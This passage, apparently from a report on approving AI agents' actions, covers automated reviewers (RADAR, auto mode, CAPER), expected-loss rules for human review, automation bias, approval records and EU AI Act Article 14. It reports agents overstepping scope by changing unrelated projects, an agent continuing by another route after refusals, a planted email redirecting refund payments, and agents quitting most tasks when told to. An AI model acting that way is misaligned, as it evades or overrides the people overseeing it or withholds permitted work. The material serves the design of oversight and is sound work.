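The comparison is weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then account for only 40% of the incidents, so incidents would be 13.5 times as common among the flagged changes, even if nobody reviewed either group. RADAR's thresholds are usually much stricter than this, so selection could explain much of its low incident rate.

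Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A fairer test would be to send human reviewers a random share of the changes that RADAR would otherwise approve, and compare their incident rate with that of the rest. With up to 25,000 reviews a day, Meta might have enough changes to detect a difference even though incidents are rare.

The low incident rate is still useful evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. A company could sort refunds the same way, approving small payments to long-standing accounts automatically and sending the rest to an employee. RADAR also delays approved changes from automated sources so that a person can reject them. A similar delay before paying refunds would give the company time to stop a bad one.

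### Probabilities and simulations in these systems

None of the three systems gives an approver the probability of a stated bad outcome, and none simulates an attack on the plan it is reviewing:

| System | What it reports | Does it try the action first? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Allow or block, with a reason for a block | No |
| Auto-review | Approve or deny, with a reason | No |
| RADAR | A risk ranking, and a model's confidence out of 10 | Only through automated tests of the code |

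RADAR's score comes closest to a failure probability, but it is a percentile, which only shows how a change ranks against others. If all of Meta's changes became twice as dangerous, the same changes would still rank in the safest 5%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command to clean up and rebuild a project can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their research system, CAPER, therefore does a trial run before a model reviews the command. It saves the current state, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives the model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

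Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They gave the same reviewing model different information:

| Information beyond the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
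| Observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer prevented slightly more harm with predicted effects than with observed ones, but it still blocked most of the harmless twins. Seeing the real effects let it distinguish the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without review. On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% with auto mode, 19.7% without review and 6.7% with CAPER. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so these results may not apply to Anthropic's product.

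CAPER can undo only what happens inside its isolated environment. It could run a script there, show that the script changed forty account numbers, and then restore them. The company would still need an imitation bank to test the payments themselves.

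## Using risk findings in an approval decision

People take time to review a plan, and they miss many of its problems. A company therefore has to decide which plans a person should review, what the approver should see, and how long an approval should last.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of the stated bad outcome, L the loss if it happens, c the chance that the person catches the problem, and k the cost of asking. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays k every time and still loses L whenever the person misses the problem, so the expected cost is p(1 − c)L + k. Asking is cheaper when

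pLc > k.

Suppose a batch of forty refunds totals $200,000, and the company cautiously assumes it will lose the whole batch if any money reaches a wrong account. At the 0.51% risk calculated earlier, the expected loss is $1,020. If people catch 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, a review prevents about $140 of that loss. If they catch 75.8%, as volunteers did with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, it prevents about $770. Both amounts are more than the review costs, which is $50 of an employee's time.

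The two catch rates only illustrate the rule. They come from studies with different people and tasks, and neither study involved refund lists. The exact rate hardly affects the decision here, because the review is worth its $50 cost if people catch more than 4.9% of problems.

The size of the loss matters more. If a mistake usually sends one payment of $5,000 to the wrong account, the expected loss is $25.50, so even a review that catches every mistake isn't worth $50. The company therefore needs to know whether a likely cause, such as a corrupted customer file, would affect one payment or all forty.

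The catch rate must also apply to the problems that remain after other checks. In the fault tree, two checks have already compared the list with the customer file, and errors in that file account for about four fifths of the remaining risk. An approver who consults only that file can't catch those errors, so the review is worth at most about $200. Someone who phones customers about changed account numbers could catch more.

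Asking too often costs more than the $50. Suppose an approver reviews ten such batches a week and catches half the problems. If extra routine requests lower that share to 40%, expected losses rise by about $1,000 a week.

### The cost of refusing good plans

Reviewers also refuse plans that are fine. If they refuse a good plan with probability f, and each such refusal costs d, the review is worthwhile when

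pLc > k + (1 − p)fd.

Volunteers using the ledger refused 14.2% of legitimate actions. If wrongly refusing a refund batch costs $500 in complaints and extra work, these refusals add about $70 to the average cost of a review. At the 75.8% catch rate, the review is still worth about $650 after all costs. It stops being worthwhile once a wrongful refusal costs more than about $5,100. A day's delay to refunds will seldom cost that much, but a delay in repairing a failed payment system might. Letting approvers ask a question instead of refusing would reduce the cost of their mistakes.

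Anthropic published no rate of wrongful refusals for its testers, so the same calculation isn't possible for the 13.6% catch rate.

### What an alarm means when danger is rare

A company could ask a person to review an action only when an automated reviewer flags it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, and the automated reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the safe ones. Makers of coding agents have reported similar rates, though for different products and tests.

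| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 490 | 99,510 | 100,000 |

Of the 490 alarms, 90 (about 18%) are real. The share of alarms that are real is rb / (rb + a(1 − b)), where b is the base rate, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate. This share would rise to about 69% if dangerous plans were ten times as common and fall to about 2% if they were a tenth as common.

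Even so, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 18%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.01%. If a review costs $50 and catches 13.6% of dangerous plans, an alarm is worth investigating when the possible loss is more than about $2,000. Without an alarm, that threshold rises to about $3.7 million. A very large transfer may therefore be worth a person's review even if the software finds nothing wrong.

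Roughly one alarm in five is real, so the approver may not find the alarms impressive. If alarms are independent, any ten in a row have about a one-in-eight chance of all being false. The approval screen could state the one-in-five rate so that a series of false alarms doesn't persuade the approver that the tool is broken.

### Where to put checks in a long task

The rule above covers a single decision. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when to ask the user during a multi-step task.

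In an initial observational study, eight people supervised commercial agents. They usually checked whether the final result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

In the model based on these observations, each step has its own probability of success, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. For each possible position of the next check, the model calculates the expected time to finish the task correctly by adding:

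- the time the user needs to confirm the result at the check;
- the probability that every step so far is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
- for each step that could contain the first error, its probability multiplied by the time to find and correct the error, redo the work up to the check, and finish the task.

A program uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the task. At each point, it chooses the next check that gives the lowest expected remaining time.

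One test task was an online shopping order with eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, so all eight would succeed only 34% of the time. If the first step failed and the user checked only at the end, the agent would have to redo all eight steps, which would take 160 seconds at 20 seconds per step. A check after the fourth step would reduce this to 80 seconds, but the user would spend time on that check in every run, even those without errors.

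Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.5%. The reduction was about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Intermediate checks were preferred by 39 of the participants.

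The participants' own judgment about when to check was less reliable. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it.

The model accounts only for time, and it assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check and that the agent can redo the faulty work. In the first study, people failed to find an error in five of 40 trials, and an agent can't reverse a payment that a thief has already received. The schedule would suit the earlier part of the refund job, for example when deciding whether to check the list of claimants before the agent calculates the amounts. Releasing the money needs its own check regardless of the schedule. Zhou and colleagues leave this kind of mandatory checkpoint to future work.

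### How software practitioners decide

Most people who approve agents' actions don't calculate expected losses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about their use of agents. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

The survey respondents roughly follow the same rule. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Most also said they were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment (82.2%) and less willing to approve actions that didn't fit the task (67.3%).

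However, only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided to read nothing. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference. If an employee has approved fifty refund batches without opening them, software trained on those approvals would learn to approve everything.

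Several interviewees also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. An approver therefore needs to see the original request as well as the list of permissions.

### One score or separate findings

A single risk score is easier for software to use than a page of findings. A program can compare the score with a threshold, put the riskiest plans at the top of a queue, and apply the same standard to every department.

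A risk score doesn't tell the approver what to check. Suppose two refund lists each have a 0.5% risk, one because two customers share a name and the other because somebody changed an account number that morning. The approver should compare customer numbers for the first list and phone the customer for the second. An approver who saw only the score would probably treat both lists alike.

Separate findings take longer to read than a single score, and in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find instead of showing more. A sensible arrangement is to use the score to decide whether to ask a person, and to show that person the two or three findings that could change the decision.

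### Fixed limits or expected loss

Ranking plans by expected loss puts the most review where it prevents the most damage on average, but it handles rare disasters poorly. A 0.51% chance of losing $200,000 has an expected loss of $1,020, while a 0.001% chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of only $500. A company that could survive the first loss but not the second should not treat the second plan as half as risky.

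The smaller probability would also be hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, showing that a risk is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. A fixed limit, such as "no agent may release more than $1 million without two approvals", doesn't depend on that estimate.

Practitioners already set limits of this kind. In the survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Fewer (23.4%) ruled out deletion completely.

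The case against fixed limits is that they don't account for probability. They require a person to approve safe, routine payments just because the payments are large, and the extra requests may make approvers less attentive. Agents and thieves can also stay below the limits by splitting a large sum into small payments.

Fixed limits are best kept for the few losses a company could not absorb or repair, and they should apply to daily totals as well as single payments. Expected loss is a better guide for everything else.

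### Automatic refusal or human override

Automatic refusal doesn't depend on a person paying attention. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version by telling agents built on 12 models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The tasks were ToolEmu's 144 test cases, whose instructions leave out important details.

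Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, which raised its safety score from 1.01 to 2.22 and left its helpfulness almost unchanged. GPT-5, which was already much safer, quit only 12%, and its safety score rose from 1.78 to 2.11.

These results make quitting seem less harmful to helpfulness than it would be for a well-specified job. Most of the agents had helpfulness scores of around 1 or lower before they were given the option to quit, so their scores had little room to fall, and stopping was often the right response to the incomplete instructions. An agent that abandoned 72% of clear refund requests would not be useful. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and another language model assigned the scores.

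A person who can override refusals can approve good plans that the software has stopped, which matters when four in five alarms are false. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that people both defer to machines that are wrong and override machines that are right. It argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before calling a person.

For the refunds, the software could refuse any action that the company always forbids, such as paying an account number that the agent has just changed. It could hold other suspicious actions until a person decides. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people are most useful where the monitor lacks evidence, and that the approval request should state what evidence is missing.

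A refusal also needs a clear scope. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate options for denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an approver refuses only a payment to one suspicious account, the agent might pay the same thief through another account. Refusing every claim that relies on the suspicious email would prevent this.

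### Whether to show the verdict first

An approver who sees a "low risk" rating before opening the payment list may read the list less carefully. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

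Hiding the verdict has a drawback too, because the approver can't learn from it, and the software may be better than the approver at recognising the danger. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, far more than the human testers did.

None of the four screens in the ledger study showed a verdict, so its results can't settle the question. As a compromise, the approver could study the facts and record a provisional decision before seeing the verdict, then reconsider if the two disagree. The extra step is reasonable for large payments but too slow for hundreds of routine prompts, and nobody has yet shown that it improves the approval of agents' plans.

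It also fails if the company asks for approval only after an alarm, because the reviewer can then infer the verdict from getting a request. The company could mix in some requests that raised no alarm. Adding one for every alarm would double the reviewing work, so this too makes sense only for the most important approvals.

### An approval record for the refunds

An approval record puts the findings in one place and preserves what the approver knew at the time. With the invented results from earlier, the record for the refund batch might look like this:

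| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | "Refund everyone we overcharged." |
| Exact action | Release 40 payments totalling $200,000, with the payee, account number, amount and reason for each in the attached list |
| Worst outcome | The full $200,000 reaches accounts that belong to no overcharged customer |
| Estimate | 0.5% to 3.3% chance that money reaches a wrong account, depending on whether attacks are rare or affect half of all runs |
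| Source and uncertainty | A fault tree and 100 simulated attacks; with so few attack runs, the upper figure could be as high as 6.6% |
| Attacks tried | One planted email in each of 100 mailbox copies; six led to a payment to the attacker, each after the agent changed a customer record |
| Evidence missing | Nobody has confirmed customer 1187's new account number by phone; no test covered attackers who send several emails |
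| Way to undo | Cancel the payments before release; afterwards, ask the recipients to return the money |

The missing-evidence entry may be the most useful, because the approver can act on it. One phone call would settle whether customer 1187 changed the account number. Without this entry, the approver could mistake an unchecked number for a confirmed one.

The entry on undoing the action follows a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues, who found that practitioners care about both the kind of action and whether they can reverse it. Deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy, although a prompt may describe both in the same words.

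The company should keep the record after the payments are made, along with the decision and the approver's reasons. In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. The company could also compare its estimates with what happened and correct any that were too low.

### When an approval should lapse

An approval should cover one exact list under the conditions the approver saw. In their survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen et al. note that an agent's information may be out of date by the time it acts, and that even a short delay between checking and acting can cause a failure. Suppose a colleague refunds customer 1187 by hand an hour after the approval. The agent's list hasn't changed, but its payment to that customer would now be a duplicate.

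Software can detect both kinds of change with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The procedure for the refunds would be:

1. When the approver accepts the list, the software stores one fingerprint of the list and another of the forty customers' account details and refund histories.
2. Just before release, it locks those records and calculates both fingerprints again.
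3. If both match, it releases the payments and marks the approval as used, so that a retry after a network error can't pay everyone twice.
4. If either differs, the approval lapses, and the approver sees what changed.

The fingerprint should cover the records containing the facts the approver relied on. If it covered the entire mailbox, every unrelated email would cancel the approval, and people would soon renew it without reading. The software would miss the duplicate refund if the fingerprint covered only the payment list. A time limit of, say, one day would add some protection against changes outside the covered records, such as a fraud warning from the bank.

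A corrected list is a new request, even if the agent changed only one digit. The screen can highlight what changed from the approved version to save time.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make human oversight compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

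- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present. Article 14 therefore doesn't generally oblige a company to have someone approve every action.

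These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
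| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For products in Annex I, the European Commission can limit particular requirements where other EU safety laws give at least equal protection.

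The refund agent would normally fall outside Article 14. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service agent that processes refunds has to meet the Act's transparency rules and data-protection law, but it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. Most companies would therefore review refund plans to avoid losses rather than to comply with Article 14.

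For a high-risk agent, an approval record could help the overseer understand the proposed action and decide whether to override it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests compliance questions, including what information overseers receive to reduce automation bias and how the system logs their overrides. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says the agent should be able to hand control to a person when its uncertainty passes a threshold.

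Applying the article to agents is still difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the article assumes a degree of control over agents that is hard to establish in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the person who approves an agent's actions is often also its user. A user who wants the refunds finished quickly has a reason not to look for problems, so a company could have a different employee approve the release.

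Stopping in a safe state also takes preparation. If someone presses the stop button after 17 of the 40 refunds have gone out, the software must have recorded which customers it has paid. Otherwise, restarting the job could pay those 17 customers again.
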